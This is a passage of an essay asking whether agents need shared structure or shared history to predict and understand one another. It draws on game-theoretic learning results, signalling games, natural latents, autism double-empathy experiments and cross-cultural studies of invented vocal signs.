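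A cook can predict whether a guest will find the soup too salty by tasting it, or by remembering that this guest sends back anything with salt in it. Tasting requires no knowledge of the guest, but it works only if the guest's sense of taste is like the cook's. Remembering works even when their tastes differ, as long as the cook has already learned how the guest reacts to salt. The second premise, in its strong form, is true only if all prediction of other minds relies, as tasting does, on the predictor's own reactions.

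Some of the mistakes people make suggest that they often predict others by consulting their own minds. The Columbia students who could name General Haig overestimated how many others could, as we would expect if they started from what they knew themselves. But brain research does not single out one method. Gallagher and Allen (2016), in *Active inference, enactivism and the hermeneutics of social cognition*, note that neuroscientists generally recognise two networks. One is for reasoning about mental states, and the other consists of "mirror" areas, which respond both when people act and when they see someone else act. They say the findings may justify a hybrid of simulation theory, in which people use their own minds as a model, and theory theory, in which they reason from knowledge of how minds work. If so, people can predict others with less knowledge about them where they are alike, and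 need more where they differ.

People can also become more alike during a conversation. Frith has suggested, in work with Wentzer that Gallagher and Allen discuss, that people who differ copy each other's gestures, expressions and vocabulary, and that the resulting likeness makes simulation easier.

### Whether low error amounts to understanding

Gallagher and Allen, who favour enactivism, object to the view that one brain understands another by inferring its hidden contents. Frith and Wentzer write that two people have probably understood each other once their prediction errors are low enough. Gallagher and Allen reply that people sometimes misunderstand each other badly without producing the errors that would reveal it. For example, a host keeps filling a guest's plate because he thinks she is hungry, and she keeps emptying it because she thinks it would be rude not to. Each correctly predicts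 what the other will do but is wrong about the reason.

They also point out that people do more than identify each other's emotions. Someone who meets an angry stare tenses up, and this is part of how she perceives the anger. They add, following Pierre Jacob, that simulation matches what another person has just done and so is not really predictive. In their view, people adjust to each other as they interact, using habits, moods and bodily skills, and sometimes reach a shared meaning that neither could have produced alone. They do not reject active inference, but they think it describes a whole organism dealing with its surroundings, or two people dealing with each other, better than it describes a brain in isolation.

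This criticism weakens the first premise more than the second. If people can predict each other perfectly and still misunderstand each other, having the same model would not guarantee understanding. Gallagher and Allen do think that what people expect depends on their bodies and culture, so they would expect an agent with a very different body to engage with people differently, though it might still be able to engage with them.

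*Active Inference and Cooperative Communication* argues against the idea that communication aims at alignment. Two people carrying a couch have to lift it together, but then one must expect to walk forwards and the other backwards. These different roles may follow from a shared plan, as a defender of alignment can say, but a carrier who calls out "go forward, not backward" is trying to get the couch moved, and does not want the other person's expectations to match her own. The paper also cites studies of joint tasks in which partners did worse when they copied each other's words indiscriminately and better when they matched only the words that mattered for the task.

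In a simulation in *Interactive Inference* (Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo, 2022), two agents coordinate using a partly shared model. They have to press the same button in a maze, red or blue, but only the leader knows which. The short route to either button runs down a central corridor, so a leader who takes it doesn't reveal its goal until the last step. The leader therefore takes a longer route round the edge, which lets the follower infer the goal early. The agents differ in what they know and what they have to do, but they share a map of the maze and an understanding of the task. Without these, the follower couldn't infer the goal from the detour.

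### What synchrony between brains can show

If communication synchronises two generative models, brain activity might show it. *Speaker–listener neural coupling underlies successful communication* (Stephens, Silbert and Hasson, 2010) tested this with functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. According to *Interpersonal Agreement and Disagreement During Face-to-Face Dialogue*, the researchers scanned a speaker telling an unrehearsed real-life story, scanned listeners hearing the recording, and then tested how well the listeners had understood it. Activity in the speaker's and listeners' brains rose and fell together, and more closely in listeners who had understood more. The match was much weaker when the story was in a language the listeners did not know. In some areas, the listeners' activity preceded the speaker's, and Stephens and colleagues found that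 listeners with more of this anticipatory coupling understood the story better.

*Measuring speaker–listener neural coupling with functional near infrared spectroscopy* used a different method, which measures brain activity with light, and also found coupling only when listeners understood the language. Listeners' brain activity generally followed the speaker's with a delay, but matched other listeners' with no delay. The listeners were not communicating with one another, so coupling does not show that two people are in contact; they may both be following the same story.

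People whose brain activity is similar might be responding to the same sounds. Kuhlen, Allefeld and Haynes (2012), in *Content-specific coordination of listeners' to speakers' EEG during communication*, tested this by recording EEG from 12 speakers and 12 listeners. The listeners watched superimposed videos of two speakers and attended to only one. Everyone saw and heard the same thing, but listeners' brain activity was more alike when they attended to the same speaker. This similarity therefore seems to depend partly on what people attend to, as well as on what they see and hear.

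However, two people can follow the same story without having the same model. Researchers measure coupling by how well activity in one brain predicts activity in another, so coupling can be high even when the two brains are doing different things. *A shared linguistic space for transmitting our thoughts from brain to brain* studied natural conversation and found that most of the coupling was between different brain areas. For example, activity in the speaker's motor areas just before a word was correlated with activity in one of the listener's frontal language areas just after it. This is closer to generalised synchrony than to the identical synchrony of the birds.

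It is also unclear whether coupling between brains produces understanding. People's brains may synchronize because they have understood each other. *Two-Person Neuroscience and Naturalistic Social Communication* describes an experiment in which Jiang and colleagues found that synchrony in one frontal area increased when pairs talked face to face, but not back to back. People can understand each other well back to back or on the telephone, so they do not seem to need that kind of synchrony. Schoot, Hagoort and Segaert (2016) criticize studies of pairs for generally not checking whether the two people succeeded in communicating.

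*Cerebral coherence between communicators marks the emergence of meaning* (Stolk, Noordzij and colleagues, 2014) bears more directly on shared history. The researchers recorded brain activity from both members of each pair at once while the pairs worked out the meaning of new signals. If each person's behaviour automatically primes the other's, their brain activity should synchronise whenever a signal occurs. If the two must instead develop a common idea of how they are using the signal, synchronisation should take longer and not depend on the timing of each signal. The results favoured the second theory, as activity in the two people's right temporal lobes synchronised over periods unrelated to the individual signals. This happened in pairs with a shared history of communication but not in pairs without one, and it did not happen when people used signals with a settled meaning.

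This is good evidence that working out a meaning together leaves a trace specific to the pair. But the pair's shared history came from interacting with each other, as it did for the students who named the tangrams, and pairs can acquire that kind of history in a laboratory.

*Conceptual Alignment*, by Stolk, Verhagen and Toni, is closer to the second premise. It argues that two parties to a conversation understand each other by using the same computational procedures in the same parts of the brain. That may well be how people do it, but both parties in these experiments were human, so the results cannot show whether a pair using different procedures would have failed.

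## How little two agents can have in common and still learn to predict each other

Game theorists specify how the players in their theorems reason, so they can study pairs of agents that reason differently. They can then ask how much two agents must have in common before one can learn to predict the other.

### A grain of truth

Suppose two friends, Ana and Ben, have lost their phones. Each day they go separately to one of two cafés, North or South, and they enjoy lunch only if they meet. Game theorists call this a repeated game, and a player's strategy is a complete plan that specifies a choice for every possible past. Ben's strategy is to alternate, starting with North. Ana thinks there is a 99 percent chance that he tosses a coin every morning and a 1 percent chance that he alternates.

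A coin would produce ten days of perfect alternation only once in 1,024 tries, while Ben's plan produces it every time. So after ten such days, Bayes's rule gives Ana this probability that he alternates:

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 1/1024) = 0.91

| Days of lunches | Ana's probability that Ben alternates | Probability she gives to the café he will choose next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50.5% |
| 5 | 24% | 62% |
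| 10 | 91% | 96% |
| 14 | 99.4% | 99.7% |

Suppose Ana assigns her 1 percent to "always North" instead, and zero to alternation. Ben's trip to South on the second day rules out "always North", leaving only the hypothesis that he flips a coin. From then on she gives each café a probability of one half every day, no matter how long he alternates.

Ana's 1 percent in the first case is what game theorists call a grain of truth, meaning some positive probability for the strategy the other player actually follows. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that players whose beliefs contain a grain of truth will in the long run predict the game accurately. If they also know their own payoffs and do what is best for themselves given their predictions, they end up playing a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy.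 The players can differ in their tastes, their patience and their beliefs about everything else.

The theorem needs slightly less than a grain of truth. Suppose Ben would give up and go to South for good if he missed Ana for a month, but this never happens. Ana has never thought of that plan, so she gives it no probability, but she does give some to simple alternation, which produces exactly the same lunches. This meets a weaker condition called absolute continuity. For any set A of possible courses of the game:

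if A has positive probability under the true strategies, A has positive probability under the player's beliefs

The guarantee therefore covers only what actually happens. Ana can predict every lunch correctly and still be wrong about how Ben would react to being stood up.

A grain of truth can be very small. If Ben's strategy involves no chance, then each day Ana divides her probability for that strategy by the probability she had given to what he did that day. Whenever she thought his choice less likely than not, her probability for the true strategy more than doubles. That probability can't exceed 1, so if it started at one in a million, his choices can surprise her like this at most 19 times.

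Sometimes Ana can learn to predict Ben without even a grain of truth. Suppose Ben goes to North on 70 percent of days, at random, and Ana starts by spreading her belief evenly over every possible percentage. She then gives each exact percentage, including the right one, a probability of zero. But after he has gone to North on 70 days out of 100, her forecast for the next day is 71/102, or just under 70 percent. She learns because she gave some probability to the range of percentages close to 70, whereas she gave none to anything close to Ben's behavior when he alternated.

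### When good reasoners fail to predict each other

Ana can't avoid the problem by ruling nothing out, because no method of forecasting works against every possible opponent. Whatever method she uses, somebody could go each day to the café she thinks less likely, and her forecasts would be badly wrong every time. She has to start with some expectations about the kind of person she is dealing with, and they have to suit the person she meets.

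Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, found a further difficulty when both players are learning and choosing their best replies. His example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they don't. Suppose each player gives some probability to the other playing heads every time, playing tails every time, or tossing the coin every time. Each could learn to predict any of these strategies. But the best reply to such beliefs is to watch what the other player does and adapt to it, and neither player allowed for the other doing that.

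The 1996 version of Nachbar's paper describes one way the game could then go. Both players show heads in the first round. From the second round on, the player who wants a match always shows heads, and the player who wants a mismatch always shows tails. The player who wants a match has then seen both heads and tails, so he concludes that his opponent is tossing a coin. He loses every round after the first but attributes the losses to chance, and he sees no reason to change because heads would do as well as tails against a coin toss.

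Adding more strategies doesn't solve the problem if players add them even-handedly. Nachbar requires, for example, that players who consider a strategy possible also consider it with heads and tails swapped. He proved that under such conditions, in many games, each player will choose a strategy the other had ruled out. If players consider only strategies up to a certain complexity, their best replies will be more complex than any they consider. If they consider all strategies, they can no longer learn to predict each other.

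Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, removed the restrictions on what players believe and how they learn. In their version of matching pennies, A wants a match and B wants a mismatch, and they play for snacks. B buys A an ice cream cone if both show heads and a milkshake if both show tails. A buys B a coke or a bag of chips when the coins differ. Neither knows how much the other likes the snacks. For players who think only about the current round, the argument runs as follows:

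1. If A expects tails, A will certainly show tails.
2. If B predicts well, she sees this coming and shows heads, so A's prediction was wrong.
3. Both can therefore predict well only if at least one of them is choosing at random, and the other predicts the odds.
4. A perfectly rational player chooses at random only if the two options are exactly equally good. If B expects heads from A with a probability of 0.127, for instance, her liking for the snacks has to balance exactly at that figure.
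5. Tastes vary continuously, and only a finite number of predictions can have arisen by any given day, so the chance of an exact balance is zero.

Foster and Young extended this to players who plan ahead. When players are only slightly unsure of each other's payoffs, with probability 1 at least one of them will never learn to predict the other. This holds even for identical twins with the same upbringing and the same way of reasoning, because each has a reason to do whatever the other doesn't expect. The result also depends on perfect rationality, since players who tossed a coin whenever two options were nearly equal might avoid this failure.

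Ana and Ben have no such conflict of interest. They could still miss each other if each decided after the first day to go where the other had gone, but they don't have to. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, points out that players don't need to be able to learn every strategy they consider possible, only what a player who is choosing well would do. If Ana and Ben each believe that the other goes to North with some fixed probability, and both start going there regularly, it is best for both to continue. Each is then doing what the other thought possible. So this kind of learning can work in many games where people gain by coordinating, though Norman's approach does not make it work in matching pennies.

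### Agents that include each other in their predictions

In Nachbar's results, a player always seems to need more complicated strategies than the ones it can predict. Two equally powerful agents would then be unable to predict each other. Computer scientists call this the grain of truth problem. Solving it requires a large set of strategies that also contains the best replies of agents who consider every strategy in the set possible.

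Small sets of strategies that contain their own best replies were already known. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player believes the other will cooperate until some round, or until somebody defects, and then defect forever. The best reply is to cooperate until the other seems likely to defect soon, and then defect first. This reply is a strategy of the same kind, so each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth. If the players also consider tit-for-tat (copying the other player's last move), their best replies no longer belong to the set.

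Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, constructed a set that contains every strategy a computer could follow and the best replies to beliefs about the whole set. They used an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. An agent can ask the oracle whether a given program will output 1 with probability greater than p, even if that program consults the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

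The oracle's random answers prevent a paradox. A program could ask the oracle whether the program is more likely to output 0 or 1, then output whichever number the oracle did not name. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be false. If it answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs each number half the time, so neither is more likely and neither answer is wrong. In the same way, two agents can each ask what the other will do without an endless regress. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), concludes that an agent of this kind has a grain of truth even among others "of equal power".

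No computer could run a reflective oracle exactly. A program could get closer and closer to its answers, but there would be no way to tell when it was close enough. Even with an oracle and unlimited time, the agents may fail if they have to learn how their surroundings work as well as how the others behave, because an agent that thinks an action might do permanent damage may never test it. Leike and colleagues showed that agents can overcome this by sometimes picking one of their hypotheses at random and acting as if it were true. Such agents come to play something close to a Nash equilibrium.

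The agents can start with quite different beliefs, but they all consult the same oracle, which settles ties the same way for everyone. The oracle could reasonably count as an example of the shared structure that some people think prediction requires. It is a strange example, though, and the agents did not get it from a shared history.

Two papers from 2025 develop this work. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* extends the proofs and constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future behaviour. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* studies agents that are part of the world they predict. Each of their hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent and all the other agents. If an agent gives some probability to the true universe, it eventually predicts itself and the others consistently.

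An agent like this treats its own choices as evidence about which universe it is in. If its partner has always made the same choices as it has, deciding to cooperate gives it a reason to expect its partner to cooperate too. Similarity between the two agents helps, but the agent could discover it by watching and would not have to know how it arose.

### Signals that start without a meaning

The players so far observe each other without talking. Lewis's *Convention* describes a simple game in which two agents need a language and don't yet have one. A lookout on a cliff can see whether the fish are in the east or the west of a bay, but a rower below cannot. The lookout can raise a red flag or a blue one. If the rower goes to the side with the fish, they share the catch, and otherwise neither gets anything. Using red for east and blue for west would work perfectly, and so would the reverse. Neither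 code is better, so the two can't work out from the flags alone which to use.

Lewis considered people who keep to such a code because each expects the others to. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *Signals* (2010), asked whether agents could arrive at a code without any expectations about each other. In one of his models, they only repeat what has worked. The lookout has an urn for each side of the bay, with a red and a blue ball in it, and raises a flag of the colour he draws. The rower has an urn for each flag, with one ball marked east and one marked west, and rows in the direction marked on the ball she draws. They put the balls back, and after a catch each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn it came from.

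At first they succeed half the time. Suppose that on the first day the fish are in the east, the lookout draws red, the rower draws east and they make a catch. The lookout's urn for east now has two red balls and one blue, and the rower's urn for red has two balls for east and one for west. The next time the fish are in the east, the chance of a catch is:

(2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 11/18, or about 61 percent

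When the fish are in the west, the chance of a catch falls to 5/12, or about 42 percent. If the fish are equally likely to be on either side, the overall chance rises from 50 percent to just over 51. But the first catch has also made the flags unequal when the fish are in the west. Red now leads to a catch one time in three, because the rower tends to go east on seeing it, while blue still leads to one half the time. The lookout will therefore tend to collect blue balls for west, and each success with blue makes further successes more likely.

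In *Learning to Signal* (2009), Skyrms and three colleagues proved that with two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, this process leads to a perfect code with probability 1. Once the code is perfect, the red flag carries one bit of information. Before it goes up, the fish are equally likely to be on either side, and afterwards the rower can be sure which side they are on.

The process can get stuck when there are more states. Suppose the fish may also be at the mouth of the bay, and there is a third, green flag. The lookout might end up raising red for both east and west, and either blue or green for the mouth. The rower goes to the mouth when she sees blue or green, and picks a side at random when she sees red. They succeed two times in three. If the lookout started to raise blue for west, the rower would go to the mouth, so he has nothing to gain by changing on his own. The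 rower has nothing to gain by changing on her own either, because she can't tell from red which side the fish are on. In simulations with three equally likely states, most pairs find a perfect code, but a minority settle into patterns like this one.

Even with two states, unequal odds can keep a pair from developing a code. If the fish are in the east nine days out of ten, a rower who always goes east succeeds 90 percent of the time without looking at the flags. The lookout then gets no reward for using different flags, so the pair may never learn to succeed on the other 10 percent of days. People and animals that can try new signals or forget old habits are less likely to get stuck this way.

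The lookout and the rower need a shared reward, flags that both can tell apart, and many days of practice. They don't need models of each other, let alone the same model of the world. They do acquire a shared history of interaction, but it begins when they start working together. The shared reward matters most, because a lookout rewarded for keeping the rower away from the fish would collect balls for whichever flag misled her.

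### Whether a common world is enough

The fishing pair were lucky to care about the same difference between east and west. Two agents from different planets might sort the world so differently that neither considered the other's strategy at all. But the computer scientist Marvin Minsky (1985) argues in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* that aliens would think in ways similar to ours "in spite of different origins", because every mind has to solve problems with limited time, space and materials.

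His first reason is economy. An animal that remembered each scene as a whole would never see the same thing twice, so it could not learn from experience. It does better to divide the scene into objects, some of which will turn up again. It also needs some notion of a cause to work out which of its actions will make a difference, and some notion of a goal to decide how to spend its time.

His other reason is that simple ideas are rare. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow once went through a few thousand of the simplest possible computer programs, called Turing machines. Most of them stopped, erased their input or went round in a loop. All the ones that did anything interesting repeatedly made a string of symbols one longer. Minsky saw this as the beginning of counting. A mind that tried out simple processes would come across counting early on, and would find any similar alternative only much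 later.

Changing one fact of arithmetic also changes many others. If 139 and 145 were the same number, 6 would equal 0, and 4 plus 5 would equal 3. Such a system would be no good for keeping track of how many things there are, so Minsky expects any aliens who count to count as people do.

He admits that his arguments are weak. They apply best to the early stages of a mind's development, and he expects them to fail for complicated ideas, which can take many forms. The experiment also has a problem, because the notation partly determines which programs come out as simplest. Turing's notation consists of rules for writing symbols in a row, which may be why making the row longer is easy.

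The philosopher Nicholas Rescher took the opposite view in *Extraterrestrial Science*, in the same 1985 collection. He agreed that aliens would live under the same laws of nature, but argued that a science depends on the inquirers as well as on nature. Creatures with different senses and needs would notice different things and ask different questions, and might sort the answers under concepts people have never needed. Even their mathematics might not use numbers, since a creature that drifted through thick gas and never met a solid object would have little reason to count.

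Evidence from humans gives Rescher some support. The Pirahã have no words for exact numbers and manage well without them, so intelligence does not always lead people to develop counting. But they can match one row of objects against another, which is a good starting point for teaching them to count. Minsky's argument is stronger as a claim about which ideas are easy to reach than about which ideas every mind will have. Two agents who want to trade fish for timber need to agree on what counts as a fish and whether one has given the other enough of them, but they don't need the same science.

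### When one agent's concepts translate into another's

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) addresses a narrower question. Suppose two agents have learned to make the same predictions about some part of the world, but explain it by different hidden variables, or latents. The paper gives exact conditions under which one agent can be sure that her latent will translate into the other's terms, whatever those terms are.

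Imagine a shop that sells sealed bags of marbles. Every marble in a bag is the same colour, either red or blue, but sizes vary at random. Ana and Ben take one marble out of a bag with each hand. Let X₁ be the marble in the left hand, X₂ the one in the right, and Λ Ana's latent, "the colour of the bag". It meets two conditions:

1. *Mediation.* Once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. Somebody who knows the bag is red learns nothing about the right-hand marble by looking at the left.
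2. *Redundancy.* Λ can be worked out from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone. Either marble shows the colour of the bag.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Ben has never thought about the colours of bags. He explains the marbles by the bag's serial number, which he calls M. All that matters is that M meets the mediation condition. It then follows that Ben's M determines Ana's Λ:

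1. Given M, the two marbles are independent of each other.
2. So the colour of the left-hand marble and the colour of the right-hand marble are also independent, given M.
3. But the two colours are always the same.
4. Two things that are independent and always the same cannot vary. So once M is fixed, the colour is fixed too.

Ben could therefore list the serial numbers that Ana calls "red". He could do the same for any other latent that accounted for the link between the marbles, however strange it seemed to Ana. If Ana had a word for bags filled on a Tuesday, there would be no guarantee that it would translate, because the marbles don't show the day and Ben might have no way to represent it. *Natural Latents* argues that its conditions are both necessary and sufficient for guaranteed translation, though concepts that don't meet them may still happen to translate.

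The temperature of a bath comes close to being a natural latent. You can measure it from a cupful taken at either end, and once you know it, you can learn little more about one cupful from the other. A bather, an eighteenth-century chemist who thought heat was a fluid, and a modern physicist can all mean roughly the same thing by "hot". *Natural Latents* applies the same idea to changes of theory. Scientists who use natural latents can be confident that their terms will translate into a later theory that explains the same observations.

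This answers part of Rescher's argument, since different theories of the same observations can share concepts. It doesn't answer the rest, because it assumes that the two agents observe the same things and have learned to predict them equally well. An alien that could not see colour would have nothing to match with "red". Wentworth and Lorell also leave the agents to work out which words refer to which latents, so Ben would still have to do what Quine's translator did with rabbits.

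They suggest that many minds will tend to use natural latents anyway. A predictor that can carry only a little information from one part of the world to another needs the smallest variable that is enough to make the prediction. If no single observation is reliable, it also needs a variable that it can read from several. A natural latent meets both needs. This argument resembles Minsky's argument from economy, but adds a theorem about what follows if he is right. Experiments will have to show whether different kinds of minds arrive at the same latents, and researchers have begun to compare the representations inside neural networks and brains.

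### Where the overlap comes from

These results support a weak form of the second premise. Ana can't learn to predict Ben if she has ruled out everything like his strategy, and no agent can consider every strategy. The lookout and the rower need a common reward, and translation requires a common set of observations. But to predict Ben, Ana needs a model in which somebody like him is possible, not his strategy or his picture of the world. For example, a person who has never lied can still have a model in which other people lie.

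The mathematics doesn't support the third premise, because none of the theorems has a condition on where the overlap came from. Ana might give alternation a probability of 1 percent because she and Ben grew up playing turn-taking games together. She might have read about alternation, or a programmer might have entered the number. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies equally in each case.

A defender of the premise can still argue that the theorems understate the difficulty. Alternating between two cafés takes a few words to describe, but an alien mind might need billions of bits to describe everything about how a person behaves. The smaller the grain of truth, the more surprises the learner may face. If describing a person took a billion bits, the grain could be as small as 1 in 2 to the power of a billion, and the limit on surprises would be a billion. At one surprise a second, reaching that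 limit would take nearly 32 years. The learner might do much better than the limit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

People who share an evolutionary and cultural past start much closer to each other, so they need far fewer surprises. This is a good reason to think that shared history is useful, perhaps so useful that agents without it could not learn to predict people in any reasonable time just by watching them. But much of what these agents lack is information, which somebody else can give them. For example, Ben's sister could save Ana most of her ten days by telling her that he alternates.

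## Understanding across cultures, neurotypes and species

If people who share a past need fewer surprises to learn to predict each other, understanding should get harder as they share less of it. Researchers have studied pairs that share nearly all of their past, such as autistic and non-autistic people from the same country, and pairs that share very little, such as African honey-hunters and the wild birds that lead them to bees' nests. The studies measure different things, from retelling a story to walking towards a bowl, so their scores shouldn't be compared on a single scale.

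### Autistic and non-autistic people

Doctors diagnose autism partly from lifelong difficulties in communicating with others, and researchers have usually looked for the cause of these difficulties in the autistic person. In *On the ontological status of autism* (2012), the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued that non-autistic people misread autistic people too. He called this mutual misunderstanding the double empathy problem. *The social self*, a 2026 review, quotes his definition of it as a "disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors", which widens the more differently the two perceive the world.

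An autistic woman and her non-autistic brother may have the same ancestors, parents, language and primary school. If they misunderstand each other because they perceive things and express themselves differently, their shared history has not made them alike enough to prevent this. The double empathy problem (mutual misunderstanding between autistic and non-autistic people) therefore bears on whether understanding requires shared structure, but it can't show that understanding requires shared history, because the two groups already share most of their history.

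Crompton, Ropar and colleagues (2020), in *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective*, tested the idea with a version of the game Telephone. The 72 participants formed nine chains of eight. Three chains were entirely autistic, three were entirely non-autistic, and three alternated between autistic and non-autistic people. A researcher read the first person in each chain a story with 30 details about a bear's surreal adventure, and each person retold it to the next. The researchers had made the story hard to predict, so guessing would not have helped much.

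On average, people in the non-autistic chains passed on 12.4 details, people in the autistic chains 13.0, and people in the mixed chains only 8.9. So autistic people seemed to inform each other as well as non-autistic people did, and less information got through only when the two groups were mixed.

However, the mixed chains did worse mainly because they started lower. The paper's regression puts the first person in a mixed chain at about 14.5 details, against 20 in a non-autistic chain. If every conversation between unlike people lost something extra, the mixed chains should also have fallen further behind with each retelling. The paper reports that they did, but its regression implies the opposite, with mixed chains losing about 1.6 details per person and non-autistic chains about 2.2.

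Only three people held that first place in the mixed chains. All three were non-autistic and had heard the story from the researcher, so they had not yet needed to understand an autistic person. They knew their listener was autistic, and Crompton and colleagues suggest they may have felt anxious or simplified the story. The three may also just have had worse memories than the people who went first in the other chains. When the researchers scored everyone against what the first person in their chain had passed on, the mixed chains still came last, with 52 percent against 59 for the non-autistic chains and 64 for the autistic ones, but the gap was smaller. The researchers also treated the 72 people's results as independent, although each person could pass on only the details that had reached them.

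Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, repeated the experiment with 311 people in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas, after a journal had accepted their plan. They used chains of six people and added a factual passage to the fictional story. About a third of the participants were not told who was autistic.

| Finding in 2020 | Result in 2025 |
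|---|---|
| Autistic chains pass on as much as non-autistic chains | Broadly the same, though autistic chains lost details of the fictional story somewhat faster |
| Mixed chains pass on less than either | Not found, for the story or the factual passage |
| People in mixed chains feel less rapport than people in non-autistic chains | Found again |
| People in autistic chains feel as much rapport as people in non-autistic chains | Not found for those telling the story, who felt less; unclear for those listening |

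The results were evidence against a difference between the types of chain, not just too weak to show one. For the fictional story, they were about eight times as likely under a model in which the type of chain made no difference as under one in which it did. For the factual passage, they were 125 times as likely. Crompton and colleagues suggest that the new participants varied so much in other ways that the effect was hidden. They also suggest that younger autistic people may have worked harder to fit in. Either could be true, but the first study had only three mixed chains, so its result may have been partly luck.

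*Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment within and between autistic and non-autistic adults* (Wilks, Foster and colleagues, 2025) replaced the story with a puzzle toy of 24 wedges, which people had to twist into the shape of a dog. Again the mixed chains did no worse. However, the two studies seem to have used the same people, so this is not an independent test. Both papers give the average age of their 154 autistic participants as 28.68.

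Other studies find differences between the two groups. Eye contact, nods and murmurs of "mm-hm" are associated with better rapport in non-autistic pairs, but *Communication in Autistic Adults* reports that autistic pairs get on better when they use fewer of them. Crompton and colleagues also cite evidence that each group is better at predicting the movements of its own members, which is what we would expect from simulation theory. But being alike doesn't always help. In one study described in *Do you feel me?*, autistic observers had as much trouble as non-autistic observers in recognising emotions in photographs of autistic faces.

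Livingston and colleagues (2024) argue in *The double empathy problem* that the idea is poorly defined and that researchers confuse it with several others. They add in The Conversation's *Do we have more empathy for people who are similar to us?* that research on it has neglected other differences that affect empathy, such as gender. Bollen and van Grunsven (2025) reply in *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis* that autism research urgently needs such an alternative to its usual assumptions. Some of the confusion appears in the chains, which measured both whether a message got through and whether people liked talking to each other. These outcomes can differ, because a listener can repeat every detail about the bear to the next person and still have found the conversation awkward.

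### Pairs who have to invent their signs

The people in the chains all spoke English. In *An experimental study of the emergence of human communication systems*, Bruno Galantucci (2005) tested how pairs would communicate if they could not use any signs they already knew. Two people sat apart and each controlled a figure in a video game. They scored by getting both figures into the same room of a small virtual building, but neither could see where the other's figure was. They could send each other marks with a pen, but the device recorded only sideways movement and the trace drifted steadily down the screen, so a handwritten letter came out as a meaningless wiggle.

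Most of the ten pairs worked out a code, some quickly and others only after hours of play. In some codes a mark stood for the symbol on a room's floor, and in others for the room's position. A pair succeeded by meeting, so the game measured coordination without anyone having to judge whether the two players had the same idea in mind.

Galantucci's players knew that the marks were messages, as the lookout and the rower did with their flags. In *Signalling signalhood and the emergence of communication*, Thomas Scott-Phillips, Simon Kirby and Graham Ritchie (2009) removed this advantage as well. Each player moved a figure around a box of four coloured squares, and both had to finish on the same colour. They could see each other's movements but not each other's colours, and they had no other way to communicate. Several of the twelve pairs never mastered the task. Those who did often began by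 both going to one colour, say red, whenever they could. Then one of them would find no red in her box and move back and forth instead. Her partner, who expected her to go straight to red, might realise that the odd movement was a message to him.

Even this depends on much that the two share. He has to see that her movement doesn't help her get anywhere, and she has to expect him to see it. Each knows that the other is a person who wants to win and has read the same instructions. Like monolingual fieldwork, these experiments can't show whether people could understand each other without a common biology and upbringing.

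Signs that resemble what they stand for make understanding much easier. In *Iconicity can ground the creation of vocal symbols*, Perlman, Dale and Lupyan (2015) had pairs play charades using only sounds that weren't words. The players quickly settled on sounds for 18 meanings, and people who had not taken part could work out what many of the sounds meant from recordings.

### Sounds and faces from other cultures

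A sound that resembles its meaning to people in one culture may not do so to people in another. *Novel vocalizations are understood across cultures* (Ćwiek, Fuchs and colleagues, 2021) tested this with wordless sounds that English speakers had invented for 30 meanings, such as "sleep", "tiger", "sharp" and "many". In an online experiment, 843 speakers of 25 different languages heard the sounds and chose between six written meanings for each. They were right 64.6 percent of the time, compared with the 16.7 percent expected from guessing. Average accuracy ranged from 52 percent for Thai speakers to 74 percent for English speakers. Nearly everybody recognised "sleep" (98.6 percent), but only about a third recognised "that".

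Listeners did slightly worse if their language was less closely related to English. Speakers of other Germanic languages got 70 percent right, speakers of more distant Indo-European languages 63 percent, and speakers of unrelated languages 62 percent. People who knew no English or other second language still got about 60 percent.

The researchers also tested 12 of the meanings in person with 143 people, who answered by pointing to one of 12 pictures. They were right 55 percent of the time, compared with 8.3 percent expected from guessing. The groups differed more in this test. Portuguese speakers in Brazilian Amazonia got 34 percent right, speakers of Palikúr in French Guiana 37 percent, and speakers of Daakie on an island in Vanuatu 43 percent. British and American participants got about 60 percent.

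Cultural distance does not easily explain this, because Berber-speaking students in Morocco got 57 percent, more than the Portuguese speakers, even though Portuguese is distantly related to English and Berber is not. Ćwiek and colleagues point out that the three groups with lower scores had not gone beyond primary or secondary school, and that schooling helps people with formal tests. The better-scoring groups may also have met more people from elsewhere, for example on the internet. If so, the scores partly reflect practice at dealing with strangers.

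The scores probably overstate how well the sounds convey meaning on their own. Ćwiek and colleagues used the three recordings for each meaning that Americans had found easiest, and the list of options helped listeners guess. Someone who can tell only that a sound represents an animal will pick "snake" if the other options are "knife", "cook", "good", "one" and "fruit". Kuleshova, Ćwiek and colleagues (2026, *Exploring the Guessing‐Game Experimental Paradigm*) played the same recordings to 200 people and asked them to type what each one meant. Fewer than 5 percent of the answers matched the intended meaning exactly, and the researchers rated 88 percent as unrelated to it. "Sleep" scored best, mostly because people wrote "snoring". No one guessed "this", "that", "one" or "many".

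The scoring was strict and counted the answer "drinking" as unrelated to "water". On a computer measure of similarity in meaning, many wrong answers were related to the correct one. Kuleshova and colleagues conclude that listeners can often tell what kind of thing a sound refers to, but rarely the exact thing. They also note that real conversation falls between the two experiments, because the situation narrows down the possible meanings without listing them. For example, someone who sees a traveller making gulping noises beside a dry well can guess the meaning without being given six options.

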